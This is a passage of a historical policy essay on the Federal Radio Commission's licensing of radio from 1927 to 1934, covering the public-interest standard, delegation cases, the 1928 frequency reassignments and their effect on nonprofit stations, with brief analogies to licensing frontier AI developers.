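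The commissioners thought it unjust to close existing religious stations, but proposed giving them less desirable assignments, such as part of the week on an inferior channel, or daytime hours that included the usual times of worship. In a separate case that year, they denied a request for a better assignment from WCFL, the Chicago Federation of Labor's station. They argued that if organized labor could have its own frequency, so could the nearly five million Masons, and that the Baptists and Catholics would be entitled to whatever the Methodists got.

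The arithmetic in this argument is sound, since there were about 90 channels for a much larger number of groups, and no way to add stations without more interference. The argument is an early form of what lawyers call the scarcity rationale, the claim that government may regulate broadcasters more than newspapers because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one.

But scarcity does not explain why a station that sold advertising served the public while a union's station served a private interest. The commissioners saw this problem and gave two answers. They argued that broadcasting would not exist without advertising, and that listeners can recognize an advertisement, "whereas propaganda is difficult to recognize". The first answer does not account for the churches and unions that paid for their own stations. The second is weak for WCFL, because listeners were unlikely to mistake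 its owner's views. The policy also gave the managers of general stations, most of which depended on advertising, considerable power over which causes were broadcast.

### Could Congress leave so much to a commission?

The Federal Radio Commission started work in 1927 without knowing what limits the courts might put on its powers. One doubt concerned delegation, the grant of rule-making or decision-making power to an agency. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts do not allow Congress to pass it on. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A station owner could argue that "public interest" was too vague to count as one.

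The Supreme Court considered the public interest standard in *FRC v. Nelson Brothers Bond & Mortgage Co* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1933). WJKS was the only station in Gary, Indiana, a steel town in a region of about 800,000 people, most of them born abroad. It broadcast programs for Hungarian, Italian, Mexican, Polish and other listeners, and safety talks for mill workers. Interference spoiled its signal as close as three miles from the transmitter. Its owner asked for unlimited time on 560 kHz, a frequency shared by two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC.

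WIBO belonged to a mortgage company and had been on the air since 1925. It employed 55 people and made a profit of $9,000 in March 1931. Its programs were almost entirely commercial. Many came from the NBC network, and listeners in its area could hear similar programs on many other Chicago stations. WPCC carried the sermons and music of a single church. Although neither station had broken any rule, the commission gave the frequency to Gary and ended both Chicago licenses.

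The commission's own chief examiner had recommended turning down the Gary station. On appeal, a majority of the judges looked at the same evidence and thought that the Chicago stations had served the public at least as well. They called the commission's decision "arbitrary and capricious".

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the commission in May 1933. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that station owners had invested subject to the government's power to regulate, which included the power to remove a station that gave good service. He wrote that the public-interest standard was not "so indefinite as to confer an unlimited power". In a passage that the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) printed in its bulletin, he explained that the standard's meaning came from its context, including the nature of radio and the "scope, character, and quality of services".

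Hughes spent only a few sentences on the standard, and the case was an easier test of it than *Great Lakes* would have been. In 1928 Congress had ordered the commission to divide broadcasting fairly among the states according to population. By the commission's count, Illinois had more than its share and Indiana less, so the commission had firmer grounds for its decision than its opinion of the programs.

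The outcome also depended on a change in the appeals process. Under the 1927 act, the appeals court could replace the commission's decision with whatever judgment seemed just. In 1930 Congress limited the court to questions of law and required it to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, unless they were arbitrary or capricious. The examiner, the commissioners and the judges all applied the same words to Gary and Chicago, but under the 1930 change the commission's reading would normally prevail.

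### Where the law stands now

The Supreme Court struck down two laws for excessive delegation in 1935 and has struck down none on that ground since. In 1943, in a case about the FCC's rules for networks, it again held that the public-interest standard was not too vague.

The most recent major challenge also involved the FCC, which requires telephone companies and other carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the payment at 25.2 percent of the revenue subject to the charge. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had in effect let the agency tax companies without limit.

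In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear what general policy an agency is to pursue and where its power ends. An agency needs more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical ones. The two laws struck down in 1935 had offered almost none. One let the president ban certain oil shipments but gave no criterion for doing so, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for industries throughout the country. Kagan wrote that the court had properly approved delegations of authority to regulate in the "public interest", but she stressed that the judges in those cases had relied on the rest of each statute to give the phrase meaning.

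Lawyers who hoped for a stricter rule took this as a defeat. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), recalls that four justices had signaled support for such a rule six years earlier. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the court has lost interest in it because the court now limits agencies in other ways. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and under the "major questions" doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress before making a decision of great economic or political importance.

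Congress could therefore probably give an agency that licensed frontier AI developers a standard about as broad as the one in the 1927 act, as long as the rest of the law made clear which dangers the agency must prevent. An agency that tried to derive a licensing system from an older, more general statute would have a much weaker legal case.

### For and against an open standard

The best argument for an open standard is that the 1912 act's detailed rules for ships and telegraphy were of little use once broadcasting began. The FRC could adjust as the technology changed. It planned to reduce the permitted frequency error as equipment improved, and it left open the possibility that record companies would make recordings solely for broadcasters. It was also cautious about letting television use the broadcast band, since most listeners in the area could not receive it.

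A narrower test would also have had drawbacks. In a 1929 case about wireless telegraph frequencies, the commission told the appeals court that if the commission could consider only interference, existing stations would keep their places forever, "regardless of merit". Any newcomer would interfere with another station, and the commission would have no basis for preferring the newcomer.

The main objection is that applicants could not know the rule in advance. Stations summoned in May 1928 had to defend their service at hearings in July, but they did not see the commission's principles until August 23. A station that had spent the previous year playing records in a large city learned only then that this counted against it.

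An open standard also made it easy for officials to justify almost any choice. WCFL lost partly because the commissioners saw "no place for a station catering to any group", while WJKS in Gary won partly because it served immigrants so well. Gary had no other station, and WJKS offered airtime to all the region's churches and charities, whereas WCFL wanted a better assignment for organized labor in a city that already had too many stations. Despite these differences, an applicant who read both decisions would have had trouble predicting how the commissioners would decide another case.

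The commission, rather than Congress, caused some of this uncertainty. The act allowed the commission to make general regulations, and it could have published many of its principles before it called anyone to a hearing. Rules that limit frequency error or require a regular schedule are easy to write and obey. Turning "a well-rounded program" or an applicant's character into a rule would have been much harder, and on those questions a station had little protection except the commissioners' good judgment.

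## Was the Federal Radio Commission able to do its job?

The Federal Radio Commission started work in March 1927 with no appropriation, engineers or lawyers, and the Act gave it full powers for only a year. It quickly moved stations back onto regular channels, but it took about five years to deal with the whistles that spoiled reception at night. By then it had a permanent mandate, more than a hundred employees and a strong record in court.

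### A commission without money or members

Congress created the commission but did not fund it. The five commissioners did their own clerical work at first, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. Hoover, still Secretary of Commerce, lent them rooms that had belonged to his Bureau of Navigation.

The Senate had confirmed only three of the five commissioners. John Dillon, the commissioner for the western zone, died on October 8, 1927. Henry Bellows of Minneapolis resigned on October 31, and the chairman, Rear Admiral W. H. G. Bullard, died on November 24. That left Eugene Sykes, a judge from Mississippi, as the only confirmed member until the end of March 1928, according to the second annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1928). In the meantime, Sykes and three unconfirmed colleagues, two of whom had joined that November, were in charge of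 American radio.

Two more commissioners resigned early in 1929, and their seats stayed empty until May. One was Orestes Caldwell of New York, who, according to the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, understood frequency assignment as a national engineering problem better than any other commissioner, past or present. After he left, Sykes was the only original member.

### A one-year mandate

Most licensing was due to pass to the Secretary of Commerce on March 15, 1928, a year after the commission's first meeting. A House committee held hearings on the question in January and February, published as *Jurisdiction of Radio Commission* (House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee, 1928), but Congress did not extend the commission's powers until March 28. Read literally, the act made the Secretary the licensing authority for the thirteen days in between.

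The Davis amendment, which extended the commission's powers, also ordered it to divide broadcasting equally among the five zones. Congress put off the handover again in 1929 and abandoned it that December.

The Federal Radio Commission later complained that its temporary status had made it harder to hire and to plan. Its first general counsel and first chief engineer agreed to serve only for a limited time. The commission did not adopt a full code of procedure for its hearings until June 1930, partly because it had expected to become a body that only heard appeals.

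### Staff, money and workload

These figures come mainly from the commission's annual reports. A dash means that the reports do not give a comparable number.

| Year to June 30 | Staff at end of year | Appropriation | Broadcast stations | Applications or other formal matters | Cases heard | New court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 31 | $102,186 | 677 | – | – | – |
| 1929 | 90 | $355,183 | 606 | 6,927 | 229 | – |
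| 1930 | – | $295,440 | 618 | 8,543 | 240 | 36 |
| 1931 | 132 | $450,000 | 612 | Over 30,000 | 321 | 25 |
| 1932 | 124 | $465,380 | 604 | Over 40,000 | 237 | 44 |
| 1933 | 237 | $872,000 | 599 | Over 41,000 | – | 20 |

In its first full year, the commission had about as much money as Hoover had said it often cost to run a single good station. Almost half of that money came from the Commerce Department's budget.

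Formal matters jumped in 1931 because the commission had just taken over the licensing of some 22,000 amateurs. But applications concerning broadcast stations fell from 3,970 in 1930 to 2,193 in 1933, largely because the commission lengthened licenses from three months to six in April 1931. Until then, every broadcaster's license had expired on the same day, four times a year. The Federal Radio Commission (1931) described the "enormous load" this put on its staff, though it had chosen the 90-day term itself.

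The commission's budget also leaves out much of what the government spent on radio. The Commerce Department's Radio Division inspected stations and reported those that broke the rules until July 1932, when the commission absorbed it. According to *NAB Reports* (1933), the broadcasters' trade bulletin, the division had $490,000 for 1932, slightly more than the commission had. The merger explains most of the commission's growth in 1933. Together the two had about $944,000 in 1932, but the combined agency was to get only $640,000 for 1934, and it laid off staff.

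### Borrowed engineers and industry witnesses

Congress provided no money for engineers until July 1928, when the commission had only two. The commission had been relying on Army and Navy officers and on J. H. Dellinger, head of the radio section at the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. Dellinger became chief engineer that August but stayed only eight months, and an Army captain took over as acting chief. The commission asked Congress to create a permanent chief engineer post with a suitable salary (Federal Radio Commission, 1929). Congress did so in December 1929, and the commission hired another Bureau of Standards official, C. B. Jolliffe.

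The commissioners also took advice from the industry they were about to regulate. They held four days of public hearings two weeks after their first meeting, and their report names 46 participants. About half spoke for equipment makers, commercial stations, newspapers or trade associations. The Chicago Federation of Labor, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Moody Bible Institute and a few universities also had speakers.

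The witnesses all opposed widening the broadcast band, and there was strong opposition to spacing channels 7 kHz apart instead of 10. The narrower spacing would have made room for about 136 channels rather than 96. The commission followed the advice on both points, which spared existing stations much competition. The wider spacing also had a technical justification, since closer channels would have caused more interference, and the commissioners considered even 10 kHz a compromise.

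Engineers and trade associations sometimes disagreed. In April 1928 a conference of radio engineers chaired by Dellinger recommended reserving 50 channels for one powerful station each. The National Association of Broadcasters and two other trade groups wanted to change existing assignments as little as the Davis amendment allowed. When the commission reassigned frequencies later that year, its plan was closer to the engineers'.

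The most obvious conflict of interest involved the lawyer Louis Caldwell. He represented the Chicago Tribune, which owned a station, at the 1927 hearings, and he represented several other stations in April 1928. That June the commission made him its first general counsel. Two weeks later it opened hearings at which about 110 stations had to defend their licenses.

The commission needed people who understood radio, and most of those outside the government worked for companies with a stake in its decisions. An agency that licensed frontier AI developers could easily have the same problem.

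### Hearings and penalties

The commissioners got through those 110 cases in two weeks by splitting into two panels and sitting late into the evening. The 1927 act let them appoint examiners to hear evidence, but they did not use any until September 1930. Until February 1931, they did not write opinions in all cases that went against a party, and a losing station could count on a full written explanation only if it appealed.

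Attending a hearing in Washington was expensive. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission admitted that a small operator would find it "virtually prohibitive" to attend every hearing that might affect him. A station with a good channel might have to defend it against one applicant after another, and could not recover its costs even if it won each time. Of the 1,035 applications the commission set for hearing in 1932, only 383 went onto its hearing calendar. Some of the others were probably weak, but the cost must have deterred people with good cases too. The commission later grouped related cases and used more written testimony taken locally.

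The commission also could not impose mild penalties itself. Fines required a prosecution, so its only direct penalty was to end a station's license. In 1930 it reported that more than 100 stations had broken the rules within six months. Most corrected the problem, and two lost their licenses in the license period that ended that April. The commission asked Congress for the power to suspend a license for up to 30 days, which would have suited many of these cases better.

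### The record in court

The commission lost some important early cases. The federal appeals court in Washington overruled its decision on the license of WGY, General Electric's station in Schenectady, New York. In another case, the court made the commission extend a construction permit because the owner had already spent a substantial sum relying on it. But the commission won on the larger questions. The court agreed that Congress could limit the number of stations, and that the commission could ban a whole class of them, in this case portable stations that moved from town to town.

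After Congress narrowed the court's power of review in July 1930, the commission rarely lost. The Federal Radio Commission (1932) reported that the court had upheld it in all nine cases decided that year. The following year it lost only two disputes, according to the Federal Radio Commission (1933). One was over the frequency it had given the station in Gary, Indiana, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. In the other, the commission had rejected its own examiner's recommendation and ended the license of a religious station in Kansas City. The court sent the case back because the station had not had a chance to respond.

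This record shows that the commission's legal authority was secure, but it is weak evidence that the commission's decisions were good, because judges could now rarely question its findings of fact and many stations gave up before a ruling. In the year to June 1932, the court dismissed seven appeals, including the University of Wisconsin's, because the appellants had not paid a deposit for printing the case record.

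### Did poverty make it lean on large broadcasters?

The commission tended to favor well-equipped stations with broad programming, possibly because it was too poor and insecure to do otherwise. Its lack of money certainly made its procedures harder on small stations. Between 1928 and 1932 it spent only about $4,400 to $6,400 a year on travel, so most owners had to come to Washington. Local visits could be very useful. In the winter of 1927–28, Commissioner Harold Lafount traveled 8,206 miles around the western zone and met representatives of 102 of its 122 stations. The commission changed many assignments as a result and reported a "vast improvement" in reception there.

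But the preference for large stations was older than the commission. Hoover had given them the best channels since 1923, and his conferences had supported him. The preference also persisted as the commission's budget grew. The commissioners published their objections to "propaganda stations" in 1929, after their appropriation had more than tripled.

The short mandates probably gave more leverage to Congress than to broadcasters. Critics accused the commission of discriminating against the South, which had fewer stations than its population warranted. Congress passed the Davis amendment in response, and the Senate confirmed all four waiting commissioners two days after the amendment became law. Commissioners who needed the Senate's approval to keep their jobs had good reason to listen to it, though the timing does not prove there was a bargain.

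Lack of money made the commission rely more on outside advice and made it harder to oppose a large station. It does not explain why the commissioners thought large stations served the public better.

### How quickly did reception improve?

On a more favorable view, the commission restored clear reception quickly and with few resources. In November 1929, Radio News wrote that radio's "major problems have been solved" (quoted by the Museum of Broadcast Communications).

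The Federal Radio Commission quickly fixed the simplest problems. In its first two months it removed American stations from Canada's channels and ordered the 129 stations operating between regular channels to move. It then gave all 732 stations new assignments that took effect on June 15, 1927, three months after its first meeting. This reduced interference in the large cities, where stations had been too close together in frequency.

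It did much less about whistles between distant stations on the same channel. By the commission's own account, these were still ruining reception in rural areas, "and indeed in all parts of the country", and complaints poured in. The best measure of this problem is the number of stations on the air at the same time at night:

| Year | Stations on the air at once at night |
|---|---|
| 1927 | 565 |
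| 1928 | 514 |
| 1929 | 400 |
| 1930 | 416 |
| 1931 | 420 |
| 1932 | 397 |

About two-thirds of the decline came between 1928 and 1929, when the commission first had its own engineers and reassigned frequencies across the country. In 1932 channels still averaged more than four stations each, though some had only one and others had dozens.

Better equipment removed many of the remaining whistles. In April 1931 broadcasters told the commission that modern transmitters could stay within 0.05 kHz of their assigned frequency, a tenth of the error then allowed. In June the commission made this the limit and gave stations a year to comply. Reception improved a great deal under the commission, but clearing up the whistles took five years. The work also relied on Commerce Department inspectors and borrowed engineers, and the commission's budget did not include their full cost.

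### From the FRC to the FCC

Congress replaced the commission in 1934 mainly because several agencies shared responsibility for communications. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated interstate telephone and telegraph companies, while the FRC licensed their radio circuits. By 1931 an American telephone subscriber could talk by radio to Europe, South America or a passenger on an ocean liner, so the division made less and less sense. In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to give both jobs to one agency, and the Communications Act created the FCC that June.

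The FCC's main new authority was outside broadcasting, over telephone and telegraph companies. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Radio Commission* mentions long-distance telephone service as part of the extended jurisdiction. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927* also describes the FCC as having even broader powers over commercial broadcasters than the Federal Radio Commission had.

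The new act repeated most of the 1927 law's broadcasting provisions in nearly the same words. Broadcasters still needed a license, which could last no more than three years and gave them no ownership of a channel. The act also kept the public-interest standard, the ban on censorship and the rule on equal opportunities for candidates. Some of the people stayed too, including Sykes, the only one of the original five commissioners still serving, who became the FCC's first chairman.

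## Who gained and who lost when frequencies were reassigned in 1928?

Between May and November 1928, the Federal Radio Commission closed 62 stations and moved most of the others to new frequencies. Large commercial stations gained the most. By 1931, almost every station with a channel to itself at night belonged to or carried programs from a network, a company that supplies the same programs to many stations. Small stations lost the most, and the number of college stations fell by about half between 1927 and 1930.

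### General Order 32

The commissioners thought from the start that the country had far too many stations. In minutes from May 1927, quoted in *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a study of the commission's early policies, they concluded that no plan could end interference unless it eliminated "at least four hundred" of the 732 stations. But they closed very few that year. Commissioner Sykes told a House committee that refusing 150 or 200 licenses would have brought enough lawsuits and injunctions to paralyze practically the whole broadcast band.

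General Order 32, issued on May 25, 1928, was a more modest attempt that summoned 164 stations to the July hearings. According to the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928), the commissioners picked stations whose service looked doubtful from their files, but they also wanted to thin out the crowded regions. Ninety-one of the stations were in the Midwestern zone and none were in the South.

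Eighty-one stations received no penalty. Twelve had to cut their power substantially, four went on probation, and five survived by merging with other stations. Of the 62 that closed, only 26 lost after the commission considered their cases. Another 32 defaulted and four gave up their licenses. Some of these owners may hardly have been broadcasting, while others may not have been able to afford the trip to Washington. Forty-seven more stations had surrendered their licenses between March 1927 and June 1928 without any order from the commission.

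### The Davis Amendment

In March 1928, Congress passed an amendment from Representative Ewin Davis of Tennessee, who thought the commission was serving the large broadcasters and neglecting the South. It required the commission to give each zone, as nearly as possible, an equal share of licenses, frequencies, hours and power, and to divide each zone's share fairly among its states according to population.

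The Federal Radio Commission published approximate figures for the zones as they stood in June 1928:

| Zone | Population (millions) | Area (square miles) | Stations | Total power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Northeast) | 27.4 | 129,110 | 128 | 228,135 |
| 2 (Pennsylvania to Michigan and Kentucky) | 28.1 | 247,517 | 112 | 109,990 |
| 3 (South) | 28.1 | 761,895 | 116 | 59,535 |
| 4 (Midwest) | 26.8 | 658,148 | 206 | 162,805 |
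| 5 (West) | 11.3 | 1,774,437 | 134 | 67,145 |

Davis had good reason to complain. The South had slightly more people than the Northeast but only about a quarter of the broadcasting power. The commissioners replied that they had inherited the imbalance and that fewer Southerners had applied for licenses.

The western zone had fewer than half as many people as any other, so an equal share would give its residents nearly two and a half times as much broadcasting per person. But the zone was so large that the same number of stations would reach much less of it. The commissioners complained that radio service depended mainly on distance and area, which the amendment ignored.

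They also disagreed about how quickly to act. Chairman Ira Robinson thought Congress wanted gradual changes as applications came in, but the other four decided to reassign the whole band at once. In 1930 the commission began measuring each zone's share with a more complicated system of units based on each station's channel type, power and hours, but it never achieved true equality. Congress repealed the amendment in 1936.

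### General Order 40

The engineers' plan of April 1928 would have created 50 clear channels, each reserved at night for one high-power station, and left room for at most 340 stations in all. Neither side in Congress's dispute with the broadcasters liked it. Davis called it "overloaded with so-called national stations", and members of the National Association of Broadcasters thought it was too theoretical.

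The commission cut the number of clear channels to 40. General Order 40, issued on August 30, divided the 90 channels available to American stations as follows:

| Type | Channels | Maximum power (watts) | Who could use them at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40, or eight per zone | 25,000, or 50,000 on trial | Generally one station in the whole country |
| High-power regional | 4 | 5,000 | Stations in two or more zones |
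| Regional | 35 | 1,000 | Stations in two or three zones, with some exceptions |
| Regional | 5 | 1,000 | Stations in all five zones |
| Local | 6 | 100 | Many stations in all five zones |

The order did not set a power limit for clear-channel stations, but a second order a week later set the limits in the table. Robinson had wanted a maximum of 10,000 watts. The new assignments took effect on November 11, 1928.

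The plan provided 40 full-time places on clear channels, 125 on regional channels and 150 on local ones. That made 315 places for more than 600 stations, so many had to share time. All 150 local stations together could use 15,000 watts of power, well below the limit for a single clear-channel station.

Commissioner Orestes Caldwell, who had warned that the Davis Amendment would wreck broadcasting, was pleased with the result. "Congress handed us a lemon and we have proceeded to make lemonade," he said. Many station owners objected, and the commission had to schedule hearings on several hundred of their complaints.

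### WGY and WCFL

General Electric was one of those who objected. It owned WGY in Schenectady, New York, and KGO in Oakland, California, which both used 790 kHz. The commission made this one of the western zone's clear channels and gave it to KGO. WGY could stay on the frequency but had to stop broadcasting for the night when the sun set in Oakland.

General Electric appealed, and in February 1929 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the public interest required a full-time license for WGY. The commission took the case to the Supreme Court, which declined to review it in 1930. The justices explained that, under the 1927 act, the appeals court had in effect been making a licensing decision rather than acting as a court.

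WCFL, the Chicago Federation of Labor's station, was in a similar position. Campbell's *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform* recounts that the commission cut its power to 1,000 watts in 1928 and then moved it to 970 kHz, the clear channel of an NBC affiliate in Seattle. WCFL had to stop broadcasting in the evening, when most working people could listen.

The federation asked for a clear channel that stations in Chicago and Lincoln, Nebraska, were using, and the commission refused. The many union resolutions supporting WCFL were sworn, unlike the letters the commission had excluded from the 1928 hearings. But according to the Federal Radio Commission's *Third Annual Report* (1929), nearly all the resolutions were copies of one mimeographed form and contained no facts, so the commissioners gave them very little weight.

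The appeals court upheld the refusal in 1930, partly because the two stations on the channel had good records and had spent heavily to use it. This does not prove the judges favored a large company over a union, because General Electric wanted to keep hours that WGY already had, while the federation wanted a channel that other stations were using. Still, courts that protect existing investments help whoever received the good channels first.

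### A university station that won and sold anyway

WCAJ belonged to Nebraska Wesleyan University in Lincoln. Education by Radio (1933), the bulletin of a group that lobbied for educational stations, describes how the commission put WCAJ on the same frequency as a station in Tulsa, Oklahoma, without telling the two stations to divide the time. The Tulsa station would not compromise, and the two interfered with each other for two months. The commission then moved WCAJ to 590 kHz and gave it one-seventh of the time. WOW, an Omaha station owned by the insurer Woodmen of the World, had the rest.

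This worked well enough until February 1930, when WOW asked for all the airtime. Three months of negotiations failed, and in September university officials had to travel to Washington for a three-day hearing. The examiner did not submit his report until the following February. The commission turned WOW down, and WOW appealed (*Woodmen of the World Life Ins. v. Federal Radio Commission*, D.C. Cir. 1932).

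The university's station director, J. C. Jensen, had little faith in the commission. Days before the appeal hearing, he wrote to the NAEB Newsletter (1932), a bulletin for educational broadcasters, quoting a colleague's charge that the commission cut off the arms, legs and head of educational stations and then let them die a natural death. "They have not yet severed our head," he added. But the commission was on his side in this case, as even the lobbying group acknowledged in *Radio Commission Defends Nebraska* (Education by Radio, 1932).

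WCAJ kept its one-seventh of the airtime, but WOW applied for it again in 1933, according to the broadcasters' own bulletin, NAB Reports. Defending the station would have cost several thousand dollars during the Depression, and the rules would have let WOW apply again soon after another defeat. The university sold WCAJ's rights to WOW for less than its broadcasting equipment was worth, Education by Radio reported. Its publisher had an interest in making the sale look bad, but the court record and NAB Reports confirm that WOW tried repeatedly to take WCAJ's time.

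The university won its case, but defending its license was so expensive that it lost the station anyway. A frontier AI developer with little money could face the same problem if competitors could challenge its license at each renewal.

### How many college stations closed?

Most counts of educational stations go back to the license histories in Frost's *Education's Own Stations* (1937). Campbell, reviewing a book by the media historian Robert McChesney, gives the book's figures for stations affiliated with colleges and universities as 128 in 1925, 95 in 1927 and fewer than 50 in 1930. The total number of nonprofit stations, including labor and religious ones, fell from more than 200 in 1927 to 65 in 1934, when they had about 2 percent of the country's broadcasting time.

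College stations were in decline before the commission existed. Their number fell by 33 in the two years to 1927, or about 14 percent a year. Some had been experiments for physics and engineering departments, which lost interest when the experiments ended. Licensing policy may also have contributed. After Hoover stopped issuing new licenses in 1925, anyone who wanted to broadcast had to buy an existing station, and companies bought some from colleges and churches.

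The decline in college stations sped up under the commission, to about 20 percent a year between 1927 and 1930. The total number of stations fell by only about 16 percent over those three years, so colleges did much worse than broadcasters in general. Many college stations would probably have closed under any system, but the reassignments of 1928 seem to have made things harder for the rest. A station limited to a few daytime hours struggled to reach adult students or persuade its university to keep paying for it.

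In 1932 the commission gave the Senate its own count of educational licensees, which Education by Radio reprinted. It had licensed 95 educational institutions since February 1927, and 44 were still broadcasting at the start of 1932. Of the rest, 23 had transferred their licenses to commercial owners, 18 had abandoned theirs, and 10 had had theirs ended by the commission for cause. The commission described the transfers and abandonments as voluntary, and the sale of WCAJ a year later was voluntary in the same sense.

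### The networks and the clear channels

NBC started its network in 1926 and CBS in 1927. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, puts their combined share of stations at 6.4 percent in 1927 and 30 percent in 1931. By then they owned or supplied all but three of the 40 clear-channel stations. After adjusting for power and hours on the air, he attributes nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting that year to the two networks. Of the 62 stations with at least 5,000 watts in 1935, only four were not affiliated with a network.

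The commissioners denied that they had favored network stations. They said they had chosen stations for their record, equipment and popularity, and that many joined a network only after getting a good assignment. They cited WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin. In the summer of 1928 they temporarily raised its power from 250 to 1,000 watts so that President Coolidge could hear it at his vacation home, and it joined a network soon afterwards.

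This is plausible, because networks wanted the stations that reached the most people, and it makes the networks' share of clear channels in 1931 poor evidence of favoritism in 1928. But the commission had created a small group of stations that were far more useful to a network than any others.

The Federal Radio Commission also saw that 40 clear channels would give listeners little choice if they all carried the same programs. General Order 43, of September 1928, barred clear-channel stations less than 300 miles apart from broadcasting the same program for more than an hour each evening, with a few exceptions. Listeners protested strongly. The Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) shows that the commission postponed the rule five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it took effect. The government did not adopt lasting limits on the networks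 until the 1940s.

### Entrenchment or engineering?

McChesney argues that General Order 40 created the modern commercial system with almost no input from Congress or the public. In his account, three commissioners with close ties to commercial broadcasting worked out the plan in unpublicized sessions with station owners and engineers, many of whom the owners employed. Commercial stations then used the short license terms to challenge nonprofits for their hours. Nonprofits that lost hours found it harder to raise money, which made them easier to challenge again.

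The account of how the commission wrote the plan is partly right. Three commissioners did prepare the detailed assignments among themselves in July and August. But the commission had discussed the general approach at an open hearing in April, and Congress had ordered it to redistribute stations, though not to create clear channels.

Defenders of the plan say it helped rural listeners. Distant stations sharing a channel caused whistles at night, so a farmer a hundred miles from the nearest station could count on good reception only from a powerful station that had its channel to itself. If the commission had divided the clear channels among hundreds of small stations, city listeners would have had more choice, but many rural listeners would have had nothing worth hearing after dark. Radio Broadcast's *New Allocation Repairs the Broadcast Structure* praised the plan as orderly and based on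 conservative engineering estimates.

The engineers were right that, with the equipment of 1928, rural service required some clear channels. But their argument was about how many stations should broadcast and at what power, not who should own them. The commission could have given a clear channel to a group of state universities, or made commercial owners set aside some evening hours for schools and unions.

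The Federal Radio Commission chose to give nonprofit owners no special credit. When New York City appealed over its station, WNYC, the commission told the court that public ownership was no reason to treat a station differently from a private one. McChesney takes the commission's label "propaganda stations" to cover all broadcasters not supported by advertising, including colleges. The commission's reasoning was somewhat narrower and mainly concerned groups that promoted a doctrine.

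Money also mattered, because few colleges could afford to run a high-power station. Even a commission with no preference between owners would therefore have given most clear channels to companies. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* raises the possibility that the new technical requirements drove nonprofits out because only commercial stations could afford the equipment.

On balance, McChesney is right that licensing entrenched the large commercial stations. The evidence that anyone planned to give the networks control of radio is weaker, and he notes that few people at the time foresaw how dominant NBC, CBS and advertising would become.

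### The Wagner-Hatfield amendment

Critics of commercial radio tried to get Congress to reserve channels for nonprofits. Senator Simeon Fess of Ohio proposed reserving 15 percent in 1931, without success. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia proposed 25 percent in an amendment to the bill that created the FCC. The amendment would also have canceled all existing licenses within 90 days so that the government could redistribute them.

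Its main champions were Edward Nockels, who ran WCFL, and Father John Harney of the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order with a New York station, WLWL. According to Campbell, by 1929 WLWL was on the air less than 16 hours a week, none of them in the evening, while the Atlantic City station on the same channel had 110. Both men wanted nonprofit stations to be free to sell some advertising to support themselves.

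They had some reason to hope for public support. In 1932 Commissioner Harold Lafount, a strong defender of commercial radio, warned the National Association of Broadcasters that an "irate public" was besieging Congress over advertising. But the industry lobbied hard. Its chief lobbyist was now Henry Bellows, one of the original five radio commissioners, who wrote that measures like the amendment "obviously would have destroyed the whole structure of broadcasting in America".

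The networks also tried to divide their opponents. NBC agreed to let WCFL have 970 kHz to itself, and Nockels stopped lobbying. By 1936 WCFL carried five hours of NBC programs a day. CBS offered the Paulists five more hours a day on similar terms, but they refused. The Senate rejected the amendment in May 1934 by 42 votes to 23. Three years later the Paulists sold WLWL to a watch company for $275,000, just over half of what the Hearst newspaper chain had offered in 1931.

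Congress asked the new FCC to study reserving channels, and in January 1935 the FCC advised against it. The FCC later set aside part of the FM band, from 88 to 92 megahertz, for educational stations. This was politically much easier because nobody had to give up an existing station.

### *Sanders Brothers* and competition

The Supreme Court later ruled that the 1927 act did not protect established broadcasters from competition as such, whether or not they had wanted it to keep out rivals. *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940) began when a newspaper, the Telegraph Herald, applied to open a station in Dubuque, Iowa. Sanders Brothers, which was planning to move its station to Dubuque from just across the Mississippi River, objected that the town did not have enough advertising or talent for two stations.

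The FCC approved the newspaper's station anyway. The appeals court reversed because the FCC had made no findings about the financial harm to Sanders Brothers, but the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that Congress had left broadcasting open to competition, in which a station would "survive or succumb" by its ability to attract listeners. Harm to a competitor was not in itself a reason to refuse a license, though the FCC could consider whether a new station would leave the public with worse service.

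This ruling broke clearly with utility law, which let a regulator keep out a second supplier to prevent duplication. But it changed less than it might have, because a newcomer still needed a frequency, and established stations had held the best ones since 1928. The court also held that Sanders Brothers was entitled to appeal, since a station facing financial harm might be the only party with enough at stake to challenge an FCC mistake. Existing stations could therefore still challenge a competitor's license in court and delay the competitor's opening, as long as they argued that the license would harm the public.

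## Did licensing become control of what could be said?

The 1927 act gave the Federal Radio Commission no power to censor, but the commission could still refuse to renew a license because of what a station had broadcast. It did this to John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, in 1930 and to Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher, in 1931. An appeals court upheld both refusals and ruled that judging a station by its past programs was not censorship. In April 2026 the FCC ordered an early review of eight ABC stations' licenses. A federal judge blocked the review in November, finding that it was probably retaliation for the network's speech.

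### Brinkley's medical question box

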